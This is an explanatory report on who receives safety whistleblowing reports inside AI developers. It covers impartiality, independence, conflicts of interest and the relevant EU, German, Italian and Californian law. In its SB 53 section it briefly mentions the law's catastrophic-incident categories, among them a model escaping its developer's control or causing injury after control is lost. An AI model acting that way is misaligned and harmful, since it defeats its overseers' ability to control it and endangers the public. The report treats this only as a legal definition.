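# Who receives safety reports inside an AI developer: impartiality, independence, and reports about executives and board members

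## How safety concerns are reported inside an AI developer

An internal report is a concern about wrongdoing or danger that a worker raises with someone inside the organisation or with an outsider acting for it. At an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the reporting person, or whistleblower, might be a researcher, security engineer, contractor or manager.

Much of what workers at AI developers report, such as harassment, false expense claims and bullying, also occurs at other companies. Safety reports are a smaller and more unusual category. The large developers publish safety frameworks, which are rules for testing and limiting dangerous models, and a worker may believe that the company has broken its own. A team may have skipped an evaluation (a test of what a model can do or how it behaves) or published a better result than it got. A model may have behaved alarmingly in testing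 without anyone passing this on. Security may be so weak that an outsider could steal the model. Violations of the safety framework, unsafe model outputs and gaps in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) are among the examples in OpenAI's current policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry.

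Workers are often the first to know about a threat to the public that arises where they work. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) gives this as its opening reason for protecting whistleblowers. It matters even more in AI, because outsiders see so little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists safety practices and pre-release testing among the areas where the public lacks information, and recommends whistleblower protection as one way to get it.

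### From receipt to feedback

An engineer might notice that the safety tests in a published report ran on an earlier version of the model than the one customers received. The engineer writes this up and sends it through the company's reporting channel, which may be an email address, a telephone hotline or a web platform. The recipient, meaning the person or department that reads the submission, first assesses whether the claim is plausible and urgent, whether it belongs in this channel, and who should be kept away from the case.

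If the report passes assessment, an investigator gathers evidence, which in this case means test logs, version numbers, notes from the release meeting and interviews. Someone with authority then decides what to correct. The company might rerun the tests, amend the published report, withdraw the model or do nothing. Finally, someone tells the engineer what happened and why. Follow-up covers all of these steps, from assessment to feedback. The European Union directive gives the company at most three months to tell the reporting person what it has done or plans to do. Closing a case for lack of evidence counts as follow-up under the directive, provided the company tells the person why.

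Up to four different parties may handle the engineer's report: the firm that operates the hotline, the recipient, the investigator and the decision-maker. At Anthropic, the first two are separate for reports that the company has broken its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. NAVEX, a company that sells hotline software, supplies the tool for anonymous reports. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, or to the company's President if they concern that officer. At OpenAI, the Compliance team coordinates the process, subject-matter experts review safety concerns, and senior leaders and possibly a board committee take part.

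The vendor named on a reporting web form usually only passes reports to the company, though a worker could easily suppose that the vendor will judge them. Companies can hire outsiders to do more than pass reports along. The EU directive allows external lawyers, auditors or employee representatives to receive reports on a company's behalf, provided they can guarantee independence and confidentiality.

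Of the four parties, the recipient can most easily suppress a report. If an investigator hides evidence, colleagues will still remember the interviews, but a recipient who files the engineer's report under "disagreement about test methods" may leave no trace that anyone else would think to look for.

### Confidential and anonymous reports

The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it but does not tell anyone else without need or the writer's consent. When a report is anonymous, even the recipient does not know who wrote it. Many web platforms, including OpenAI's, still let the recipient ask the anonymous writer questions and read the replies.

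Littler, an employment law firm, warns that anonymous complaints are much harder to investigate and that companies often substantiate fewer of them. The use of anonymity also differs by place. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) found that 71.5% of people who made reports in its data on listed US companies gave their names, while a press release on the legal news site Mondaq put the median share of anonymous reports at European organisations at 65%.

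At an AI developer, anonymous reporting may also offer less protection than it appears to. If only four people ran an evaluation, a report that describes it in useful detail narrows the possible authors to those four. The author's anonymity then depends more on the discretion of whoever reads the report than on the reporting software.

### Executives, the board and its committees

Executives run the company day to day, and in most companies the heads of legal, compliance and human resources all answer to the chief executive, directly or through someone else. The board of directors can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Some directors may be executives themselves. An independent director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company's management.

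Boards delegate some subjects to committees of a few directors. OpenAI's board, for example, has a Safety and Security Committee. Listed companies in the United States have an audit committee. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, as quoted in the National Law Review's *A high number of internal whistleblowers "reflects a positive feedback culture"*, makes that committee responsible for procedures to receive complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. This gives a precedent of more than twenty years for sending reports to directors instead of managers, though Congress created it for accounting complaints, not model safety.

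A report about a team leader can go to more senior managers without much trouble. By default, a report about the chief executive goes to people whose pay and careers the chief executive controls. If a report is about the board, there is nobody more senior inside the company to receive it.

### What AI workers have asked for

In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter that became known as "Right to Warn". They argued that they were among the few people able to hold the companies to account. They asked for a verifiably anonymous process for raising risk-related concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, all of which are outside the ordinary chain of management. "Verifiably anonymous" means that users can check the anonymity themselves instead of taking it on trust.

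Many of the current and former insiders interviewed by the AI Whistleblower Initiative did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting channel. One felt poorly informed about the procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected that using the channel would lead to quiet, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. These interviews are evidence that such doubts exist, but they don't measure how common the doubts are, because people who agree to talk to an advocacy group are not a random sample of AI staff.

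Doubt about who will handle a report affects what a company learns. Compliance officers told Welch and Stubben that some employees file a report with almost no detail to see who responds, and share the rest only if they trust that person. If they don't, the company may never learn the details. Welch and Stubben found that reports with little detail were particularly useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines.

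### The case for reporting internally first

The European Union directive gives the usual argument for reporting internally instead of going straight to a regulator. Recital 47, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the directive's binding articles, says that information about a breach should quickly reach the people closest to the problem, who are best able to investigate it and have the power to fix it. This is a strong argument in the case of the engineer above. Colleagues can check the version numbers in an afternoon and stop a release the next morning, while an outside authority would first have to learn what the tests were.

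However, the legislators encourage workers to report internally first only where the channel can reasonably be expected to work, in particular where the worker believes the organisation can deal with the breach and sees no risk of retaliation. Recital 62 lists cases where an authority would be better placed to act, including a breach that involves the person with ultimate responsibility, a risk that someone will destroy evidence, and a danger to health or safety that needs urgent action. Some of the most serious reports an AI worker could make fit more than one of these cases.

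*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) provides the largest body of evidence on whether internal reporting does any good in practice. NAVEX gave Stubben and Welch access to nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies, without names or free text. They measured how actively each company used its system by the number of reports, the amount of information in them and how often managers reviewed them. They then tested whether companies with more reports later had more trouble, as expected if reports simply track misconduct, or less, as expected if reports help managers fix problems early.

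They found less. More reports went with fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The authors gave effect sizes from an earlier draft, which covered over 900 companies, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018):

| Change associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in use of the system | Following year | Following three years |
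|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlement amounts | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

They found no sign that busy internal systems went with more reports to regulators.

These are associations, and good management could explain them. Companies that used their reporting systems heavily were also more profitable, and those with weaker governance used them less, so a well-run company might receive more reports and face fewer lawsuits without one causing the other. The regressions control for related variables, which makes this explanation less likely but cannot rule it out. The study is still strong evidence against treating a low number of hotline reports as a good sign.

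Stubben and Welch's data are less informative about AI safety. Of the reports, 54.9% concerned human resources matters such as discrimination and harassment, 15.7% business integrity, 11.8% misuse of company assets and 0.7% accounting. Another 8.1% concerned workplace safety, which covers hazards to staff, not dangerous models. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) gives a median of 1.65 reports per 100 employees for 2025, a record. At that rate, a developer with 4,000 staff would receive about 66 reports a year, and about 36 of them would concern human resources if the mix resembled Stubben and Welch's. A department used to that caseload may not recognise a misreported evaluation when someone raises one.

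### Two much-quoted figures

Discussions of AI whistleblowing rely on two statistics: that about 75% of successful whistleblowers reported internally first, and that over 90% of retaliation cases involve people who reported internally. Both have a real source, but people often read more into them than it supports.

The widely cited 75% figure comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards to people whose information leads to successful enforcement. According to the SEC's *OWB 2021 Annual Report* (2021), about 60% of the year's 108 award recipients, or about 65 people, were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. More than 75% of those insiders had raised the concern internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance staff already knew. Mazzella and Schulman, in *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect In Internal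 Reporting*, estimate that roughly 16 insiders went to the SEC without raising the matter at work. The 75% figure therefore represents about 49 people, fewer than half of all recipients, and some of them may never have reported anything internally.

The figure is also dated. The share had been above 80% in earlier years, and the SEC dropped the statistic from its 2022 report without explanation, as *Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023) points out.

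A more serious limit is that the count includes only people who went to the SEC. It leaves out workers whose employer fixed the problem and those who gave up, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of workers report internally. It does support the narrower conclusion that in most of these insiders' cases, someone at the company had a chance to deal with the matter before the regulator heard of it.

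The retaliation figure comes from *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues. They read the reported court decisions from 2010 to 2018 under the two main US laws that protect corporate whistleblowers, Sarbanes-Oxley and the Dodd-Frank Act, and found 102 that made clear how the employee had reported. The alleged retaliation followed a purely internal report in 91% of these cases, a purely external one in 5%, and both kinds in 4%. Nineteen of the cases included a ruling that illegal retaliation had occurred, and 18 of those (95%) involved internal reports only. AIWI has attributed a 95% figure to the SEC, but it matches this count of 18 in 19. The SEC had brought only four anti-retaliation actions by the time of its 2021 report.

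Kohn is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, and the paper argues for changing the law in their favour, but neither fact is a reason to doubt the count. However, the count does not support the conclusion Kohn and colleagues draw from it, that people who report internally face higher rates of retaliation. Calculating those rates would require knowing how many people reported internally and how many reported externally, which the study does not include. If nearly everyone reports internally, then nearly all retaliation cases will involve internal reports, even if reporting externally is far more dangerous for each person who does it.

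People who reported outside the company, whether or not they also reported internally, account for 9% of the cases, but the relative risk of the two routes depends on their share of all reporting persons. If that share is also 9%, the two routes are equally risky by this measure. If it is 30%, a purely internal report is about four times as likely to end in such a case. If it is 2%, going outside is about five times as likely to do so. *Are Most Whistleblowers Just Rogue Employees Out For a Buck?*, by Posner, cites a survey of 4,600 employees in which only 2% reported misconduct externally. But that survey covered misconduct of every kind, not just the securities violations behind these lawsuits, so it does not establish the share needed here.

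Court decisions leave out people who settled, people who never sued, and people whose employer never found out that they had gone to the SEC, which accepts anonymous tips. This last group may well be safer for having reported outside the company, as Kohn and colleagues suggest, but the 91% doesn't measure how much safer. For an AI worker deciding whom to tell, the count does show that 18 people told only their employer, and later rulings found that the employer had illegally punished them for it.

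## What "impartial" and "independent" mean in whistleblowing standards

Whistleblowing standards call the recipient of a report impartial if they will judge it fairly, and independent if they can do so without suffering for it, though the standards often don't separate the two terms. Employees who test a reporting channel with a report that contains almost no detail need to find out whether the recipient has both qualities before they submit the full one.

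Impartiality means handling and deciding on a report without favouring any side. It protects both the reporting person and the person concerned, meaning the one who is accused or whose decision is questioned. A recipient who automatically believes whistleblowers or managers is not impartial. Independence is about the recipient's position. Recipients are independent if the people affected by a report cannot direct how they handle it, or reward or punish them for it.

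A recipient can have either quality without the other. Suppose a compliance manager receives the engineer's report that the published safety tests ran on an earlier version of the model than the one customers got. The manager knows neither the engineer nor the evaluation team, reads the test logs and finds that the engineer is right. The decision is impartial, but the manager is not independent. The finding delays a launch that the head of product wanted, and the head of product sets next year's budget for the compliance department, so the manager could lose their job because of the finding.

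Now suppose the report goes to a retired professor whose five-year contract nobody at the company can change or end early. The professor is about as independent as a paid recipient can be. But the professor once supervised the doctorate of the evaluation team's leader, and closes the case after a friendly phone call without opening the logs.

Impartiality and independence overlap. The head of product's power over the budget is also a tie that could sway the compliance manager, and any such tie, whether personal, hierarchical, professional or financial, is a conflict of interest even if the manager resists it. The professor can withdraw from this one case (recusal) and let someone else decide. But if the compliance manager hands the case to a colleague, the head of product controls that colleague's budget too, so a company has to arrange independence before any report arrives. Independence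 is also easier to check from outside, because a worker can find out who sets the recipient's pay but cannot inspect the recipient's motives.

### The European Union directive

Article 9(1)(c) of the European Union directive requires companies to designate an "impartial person or department" to follow up on reports. That person or department may also receive the reports, and must stay in contact with the reporting person, ask for more information where necessary and give feedback.

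The article does not mention independence. Article 5 of the directive defines fourteen terms, but not "impartial" or "conflict of interest". National legislators, courts and companies therefore have to work out what would make a recipient partial.

Read literally, Article 9 also leaves a gap in who may receive reports, because it requires impartiality only of whoever follows up on them. A company could let an assistant to the head of research open the reports and have an impartial investigator handle those the assistant passed on. If the assistant threw a report away, the company would breach the article's separate duty of diligent follow-up, but someone would have to find out that the report had existed before the breach could be addressed.

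Recital 56 partly closes the gap because it covers the people who receive reports as well as those who follow up. It calls for a function that ensures "independence and absence of conflict of interest". Courts can use a recital to interpret the articles, but it does not itself create a duty.

In smaller entities, the European Union's recital allows the role to be a second job for an officer who is well placed to report directly to the head of the organisation, such as the chief compliance officer, the head of human resources, a legal or privacy officer, the chief financial officer or a member of the board. The recital treats this closeness to the top as an advantage. For most reports it is, because a recipient with direct access to the chief executive can get a problem fixed quickly. But it becomes a conflict of interest when the report is about the chief executive, to whom many of these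 officers owe their jobs.

Recital 56 also does not define "smaller". Article 8 requires private companies with 50 or more workers to have a reporting channel, and lets those with up to 249 share resources for receiving and investigating reports. It might therefore be sensible to read "smaller" as up to 249 workers, but the text does not adopt that limit. A developer with several thousand staff could not plausibly rely on the concession.

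Article 12 of the directive sets out a test of independence for the external channels that public authorities run. These channels count as "independent and autonomous" if they keep information complete and confidential, prevent unauthorised staff from accessing it, and store it durably enough for later investigation. Because these criteria cover only information security, a channel could meet them even if a minister could dismiss all its staff. Article 12 is therefore of little help in deciding what independence should mean inside a company.

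### German and Italian law

A directive requires member states to pass laws to carry it out. Companies have to follow those national laws, some of which are more specific about the recipient.

Section 15 of Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz*, 2023) makes the people who run an internal reporting office independent in carrying out that work. They may have other duties if the employer ensures that these do not cause conflicts of interest. The employer must also ensure that they have the necessary expertise.

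This puts into binding law what the directive says only in a recital. The natural reading of section 15 is that a manager may not tell the reporting office how to decide a case. But the act gives the office's staff no special protection against dismissal, so they have only the protection of ordinary employment law. The definition above covers direction, reward and punishment, and section 15 deals fully only with direction.

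Italian law requires the recipient of reports to have "autonomy". Italy's anti-corruption authority, ANAC, takes this to mean both impartiality and independence, according to guidance on reporting channels from the staffing company Humangest (2024). The employer may choose as the recipient an individual inside the organisation, an internal office whose staff need not work on reports full-time, or an outsider. According to *Linee Guida Anac sul Whistleblowing* (Grella, 2025), ANAC later consulted on how to guarantee the recipient's independence and handle conflicts of interest, then adopted new guidelines in November 2025.

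ANAC's new guidelines keep both requirements. According to the builders' association ANCE (2026), they also cover recipients who hold a second post, such as data protection officer. A data protection officer who ran a reporting channel would have to check their own handling of the personal data in it. ANAC can fine organisations whose channels do not meet the legal requirements, so its guidelines have more force than ordinary advice.

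### ISO 37002

Other texts are only advisory. One is *Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021), a set of guidelines for reporting systems from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The guidelines are based on the principles of trust, impartiality and protection, which apply to all four steps of the process (receiving, assessing and addressing reports, and concluding cases). They therefore recommend impartiality from the moment a report arrives, whereas Article 9 requires it only in follow-up.

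The standard assigns the work to a "whistleblowing management function", which it defines as the person or people with the responsibility and authority to operate the system. It treats this function separately from top management and from the governing body, which in a company is usually the board. The definition does not mention independence.

ISO defines an investigation as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for establishing facts and evaluating them objectively. A note adds that the organisation may conduct the investigation itself, so investigators need not be independent of the organisation. ISO presumably means that they must be independent of the people inside it who have something to gain or lose from the result.

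Safecall's *ISO 37002 Whistleblowing Standards* reports that the standard also recommends that at least one channel should lead to an authority outside the normal management hierarchy. Safecall sells reporting hotlines, so this recommendation suits its business. However, a hotline that forwards every report to a manager would not meet the recommendation, because the manager would still decide what happened next.

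The training and certification company PECB points out in *ISO 37002:2021 Whistleblowing management systems* that the main clauses of ISO 37002 use "should" throughout. According to Safecall, organisations cannot be certified against ISO 37002, although they can be certified against ISO's anti-bribery standard. If an AI developer announces that its channel follows ISO 37002, it is therefore giving its own opinion, which it cannot support with a certificate.

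### Transparency International's principles

*Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Terracol, 2022), published by the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, gives the most specific advice on who should receive reports. Its principles are designed to meet the standards of both the directive and ISO 37002, and in places to go beyond them. Like ISO's, they are not binding.

Terracol treats independence as part of impartiality, defining an impartial recipient as one who is free from conflict of interest and has sufficient independence. A company that promises an "impartial" recipient therefore commits to more under this definition than under Article 9, which does not define the word.

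The principles call the recipient the whistleblowing officer or, in bigger organisations, the whistleblowing office. The officer should have direct and ready access to the board, and should report both to the board and to the head of the organisation. An officer who reported only to the chief executive would have no one to turn to if the chief executive told them to drop a case. Reporting to the board as well lets the officer tell it about such an order, which may deter the chief executive from giving one.

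There should also be a procedure for reports about the officer. Without one, a complaint that the officer suppressed an earlier report would go to that same officer. For larger organisations, Terracol also recommends a complaints mechanism, independent of the people who handle reports, for cases where they failed to follow up or give feedback. Both the reporting person and the person concerned should be able to appeal if they think the follow-up was unfair or poor. An appeal would help in the example above, where the retired professor's independence protects bad decisions as well as good ones.

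Terracol adds in a footnote that in larger organisations the officer should preferably be neither an executive nor a board member. Terracol does not explain why, but the likely reason is that executives make many of the decisions that people report, and directors, who are supposed to supervise the system, would be supervising themselves. This is consistent with recital 56, which accepts finance chiefs and directors only in smaller entities. The footnote gives no staff threshold for "larger", though Terracol elsewhere counts private organisations with fewer than 50 employees as small.

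The officer may hold another post, preferably one that doesn't involve managing other employees, but the organisation should make sure the officer still has enough time for reports. Even an officer with no conflict of interest and a secure contract may leave a safety report unread for three weeks because the other job comes first.

Terracol relaxes the standard for line managers, who should also be able to receive reports because people most naturally take a problem at work to their manager. The organisation should warn staff, however, that a manager may not offer the same guarantees of impartiality, confidentiality or effectiveness as the officer. The principles accept a less impartial recipient so that the organisation hears about problems workers might never take to an official channel. They are stricter about the investigation that follows. Whoever carries it out or oversees it should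 be sufficiently independent of the person concerned, other interested parties and the whistleblower.

### Four kinds of conflict of interest

Neither Article 9 nor Terracol's advice on the officer specifies which ties amount to a conflict of interest. For a safety report, the ties to look for are earlier involvement in the matter, a reporting line to the person concerned, a professional duty to the company and a financial stake.

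A recipient who signed off on the release that a report criticises is clearly too involved in the matter to handle the report. A harder case is a compliance officer whom the evaluation team asked in March whether its published results had to state which version of the model it had tested. The officer did not know that the version was about to change and said no. The engineer's report, which arrives in June, does not mention the officer. The officer did nothing dishonest, but if the engineer is right, the officer's advice helped to cause the problem.

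The officer should step aside, which causes little trouble if somebody else can judge the case. At an AI developer, finding that person may be difficult, since the few people who understand a test well enough to tell whether it was sound have often helped to design it. One solution is for the designer to explain the test as a witness and for someone else to decide. In some posts, this conflict is part of the job. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, carries out the Responsible Scaling Policy and also receives reports about breaches of it.

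**A reporting line to the person concerned.** This conflict can appear after the case has begun. Suppose the engineer's report blames the leader of the evaluation team, who has no power over the compliance officer. Two weeks later the investigator finds an email in which the chief operating officer, to whom the compliance department reports, told the team to reuse the old results to keep the launch date.

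A check that compared the names in the report with the recipient's superiors would have found nothing. The European Union directive's definition of the person concerned has the same limitation, because it covers only people the report or public disclosure refers to. The recipient therefore needs to repeat the check whenever the evidence implicates someone new. Passing the case to a deputy does not help, since the deputy answers to the same chief operating officer. The compliance officer has to be able to bypass management, and Terracol's recommended direct line to the board would allow this.

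**A professional duty to the company.** An in-house lawyer's client is the company. Suppose the lawyer who receives the engineer's report owns no shares, has no tie to the evaluation team, does not fear the chief executive and believes the engineer. The lawyer may still run the investigation under legal privilege, which in the United States, for example, can let a company withhold communications with its lawyers from courts and regulators. The lawyer may also advise colleagues to put as little as possible in writing. Article 3 of the directive leaves the law on legal privilege unchanged.

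This is proper work that good lawyers do for their clients every day, but its purpose has shifted from correcting the published test results to limiting the company's liability for them. Often the same action serves both purposes, because a quick correction is also the best defence. When the two conflict, the lawyer has a duty to favour the company's defence. Recusing that lawyer would not help, because every other lawyer in the department has the same client. The company would do better to have one person defend it and someone without that duty decide on the report.

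The person investigating a report may have a financial stake in the outcome, because technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares. For example, a compliance officer might earn $250,000 a year and hold shares worth $1 million. If upholding the engineer's report delays the launch and the shares fall by 10%, the officer loses $100,000, or nearly five months' pay. If most of the staff hold shares, as they may at a young company, whoever takes over the case is likely to have a similar stake.

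But a stake in the company might also make the officer more eager to find problems early, because a shareholder loses money if the company hides a problem and it comes out later. In Stubben and Welch's data, companies with more internal reports went on to face fewer lawsuits. This argument works best for harms that would hurt the company while the officer still owns the shares, such as a lawsuit from customers. It is much weaker for a danger that would fall mainly on the public or take years to appear, because the cost of delaying the launch is immediate. Many of the most serious safety reports would concern such dangers.

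Neither Article 9 nor Terracol's advice on the officer limits how many shares the recipient may hold, although the general requirement to be free of conflicts of interest seems to cover a large shareholding. A company could reduce the conflict by paying the recipient entirely in cash, or by requiring someone without shares to approve any decision to close a safety case.

### Can an employee be independent of the employer?

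Employees who handle reports are not strictly independent of the company, because it pays them and can dismiss them. This may not matter much for a report about one colleague, since the company has no reason to favour either side. But the directive's definition of the person concerned includes legal persons, so the accused can be the company itself. A report that a developer released a model in breach of its own safety framework may not name any individual, in which case any employee who handles it is judging their employer.

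In all of these standards, an independent recipient is safe from the particular people a report affects but can still depend on the organisation for a salary. The directive lets a company run its channel with its own staff. German law calls the staff of an internal reporting office independent even though they remain employees, and ISO uses the same word for an organisation's investigation of itself. Terracol asks only for "sufficient" independence, which an organisation may achieve through its structure, governance and procedures, according to its size and resources.

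This position is defensible. Someone with no connection to the company could not order new tests and would need insiders' help even to find the notes of the release meeting. An outsider hired by the company would still depend on it for payment. The safeguards should also work for most reports, which are about people well below the top.

Safeguards are weaker where the person affected by a report also controls them. Under Terracol's principles, the board gives the head of the organisation overall responsibility for the reporting system, and the head assigns an officer to run it. The officer's authority therefore comes through the chief executive. Direct access to the board lets the officer complain about pressure, but it does not prevent the chief executive from cutting the officer's pay or ending the appointment before the board next meets. A rule that only the board may dismiss the officer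 or set the officer's pay would prevent this, but Terracol's advice on the officer does not include one.

Protection against retaliation could fill some of this gap, and the voluntary texts are broader here than the binding one. ISO includes anyone involved in a whistleblowing process among those whom detrimental conduct can harm, and Terracol would protect everyone who takes part in following up a report. The directive protects reporting persons, those who assist them, and connected people such as colleagues and relatives, but it does not list recipients. While it explicitly protects the engineer, a compliance officer who lost their job after upholding the engineer's report would have to persuade a court that a recipient counts as a connected colleague or as someone who assists in the reporting process.

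## What the law requires of AI developers' channels

California was the first place to require a reporting channel specifically from AI developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and added section 1107.1 to the state's Labor Code. European Union law covers developers through a general duty on employers, and US securities law covers some of them through a duty on listed companies. These laws differ considerably in how much they specify about who receives reports.

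### Who has to follow SB 53

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to provide an internal channel. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which might have given an outsider a reason to check whether a company's channel worked.

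As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer and xAI as a frontier developer below the revenue threshold. Anthropic now belongs on the list of large developers too. Its 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, about nine times the threshold, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and it had already published a compliance framework under SB 53 in December 2025. xAI probably also qualifies, because affiliates' revenue counts and xAI merged with the social network X in 2025. Google, Meta and Microsoft far exceed the revenue threshold, so their status depends on how much computing power they used on their largest models. They rarely disclose this, but any company whose models compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's has very likely passed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations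 by now.

Section 1107.1 gives its rights to these companies' "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a model injuring someone after its developer has lost control of it, and a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to injury or loss of property. It is unclear how many people this covers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one could include only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. The definition excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

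A covered employee can use the channel to report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must be of a type listed in the law, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

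The second ground will probably be more useful. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose the engineer found that the published tests for help with biological weapons were run on an earlier version of the model. Publishing those results could violate the prohibition even if the model turned out to be harmless, so the engineer would not need to estimate how many people it might kill. If the tests instead measured how often the model gives bad tax advice, the engineer might not be a covered employee, and the channel would not have to take the report.

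### California's anonymous internal process

Section 1107.1, as reproduced on FindLaw, requires a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send the reporting person a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that a report is not shared with anyone accused of wrongdoing in it.

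The section does not specify who receives the reports or require that person to be impartial, independent or free of conflicts of interest, so a company could give the job to its head of research. A worker could argue that a process is not "reasonable" if complaints about a rushed release go to the executive who rushed it. That seems a good argument, but the act does not define "reasonable", and the worker would have to go to court to find out whether the argument holds.

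The Institute for Law & AI worries that people could be deterred from reporting if the recipient is an in-house lawyer, whose duty is to the company, or an executive who could be the subject of a report. It adds that SB 53 sets no confidentiality rules for the process and does not explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report.

The feedback and sharing duties partly make up for this. A recipient who suppressed the engineer's report would have to write to the engineer every month about an investigation that was not taking place. Lying would leave a series of dated false statements. Directors who read the quarterly file could also ask why a case had stalled. However, the section does not specify who prepares that file, and a recipient who prepares it could leave out the suppressed report.

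Quarterly sharing also puts the reporting person at risk, because officers receive the reports as well as directors. Suppose the engineer describes the mismatch between versions without accusing anyone. If the head of product is an officer, they will receive the report within three months and may recognise its author from the details. A summary without identifying details would reduce this risk, but it may not satisfy a duty to share "the disclosures and responses".

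A developer that chooses a more independent recipient than California requires may leave employees who report to that recipient without protection under Section 1107.1. The section prohibits retaliation for reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the issue. This list does not include an outside law firm or, read literally, a compliance officer who has no responsibility for safety incidents and no authority over the reporting employee.

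A court might well treat a report made through the official process as a report to the people who run it, and the Institute for Law & AI reads the section as protecting covered employees who use the process. But a developer that appoints an outsider should state in its policy that it will not retaliate against anyone who reports to that outsider.

The institute also found that anyone who believes a concern in good faith may use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause" for the belief. So an engineer with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the section if the company then dismissed them.

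The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or about 70 seconds of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Lawsuits are a more serious deterrent. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### How the AI Act brings in the whistleblower directive

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches in listed areas of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to infringements of that act. The European Commission said that protection against retaliation would not automatically cover AI Act reports until 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Before then, a report was protected only if it fell under another area that the directive covers, such as product safety or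 data protection.

On the same day, the Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). How the recipient handles a report therefore matters more, because from August a report they might previously have treated as a technical disagreement could be evidence of an infringement that carries a large fine.

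The AI Act relies on the EU Whistleblower Directive, rather than a separate rule, to govern who receives reports inside a company. Article 9 of the directive requires an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. Workers can also report directly to the European Commission's AI Office, which accepts anonymous reports through the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

Article 87 covers infringements of the act, so it covers a breach of a company's own safety framework only if the breach also infringes the act. It often would, because providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks (broadly, risks of large-scale harm) and report serious incidents. The engineer's employer probably infringed the act if it gave the AI Office test results from the wrong version of a model, but probably not if it broke a voluntary promise to publish its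 results within 30 days of a release.

### European subsidiaries and group-wide channels

Each legal entity with 50 or more workers must have a channel, and US developers usually employ their European staff through subsidiaries. Suppose a developer has 300 workers in an Irish company, 120 in a German one and 30 in a French one. The Irish and German companies need channels, but the French one does not unless France requires one after a risk assessment. The directive does not require the American parent to have a channel for its staff in California. If the developer spread the same 450 workers evenly over ten subsidiaries, none would need a channel.

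In written replies in 2021, the Commission said the directive requires every subsidiary with 50 or more workers to have its own channel, even if headquarters also runs a central one. This rules out the single headquarters channel that large groups would generally prefer. On the Commission's reading, subsidiaries with up to 249 workers may use the parent's investigators, but workers must know that someone at headquarters may see their report and must be able to object. The subsidiary remains responsible for giving feedback and dealing with the breach.

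Germany took a different view from the Commission. Its whistleblower act lets a third party run the internal reporting office, and under the government's explanatory memorandum that third party can be another company in the same group. Denmark also allows group-wide channels. Subsidiaries are bound by national law, so a German subsidiary can use its parent's channel for now, with some risk that the Court of Justice of the European Union will side with the Commission.

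For a report about a model, this dispute affects both how impartial the recipient is and how much they can do. Under the Commission's reading, an engineer in Munich reports to someone local, perhaps the human resources manager of a 120-person office. That manager had no part in the decision to release the model, which helps impartiality. But the test logs and the people who could stop the release are in San Francisco, and the manager cannot order anyone there to cooperate. With a group-wide channel, the report goes to a compliance department that can get the logs in an afternoon, but that department answers to the executives who approved the release.

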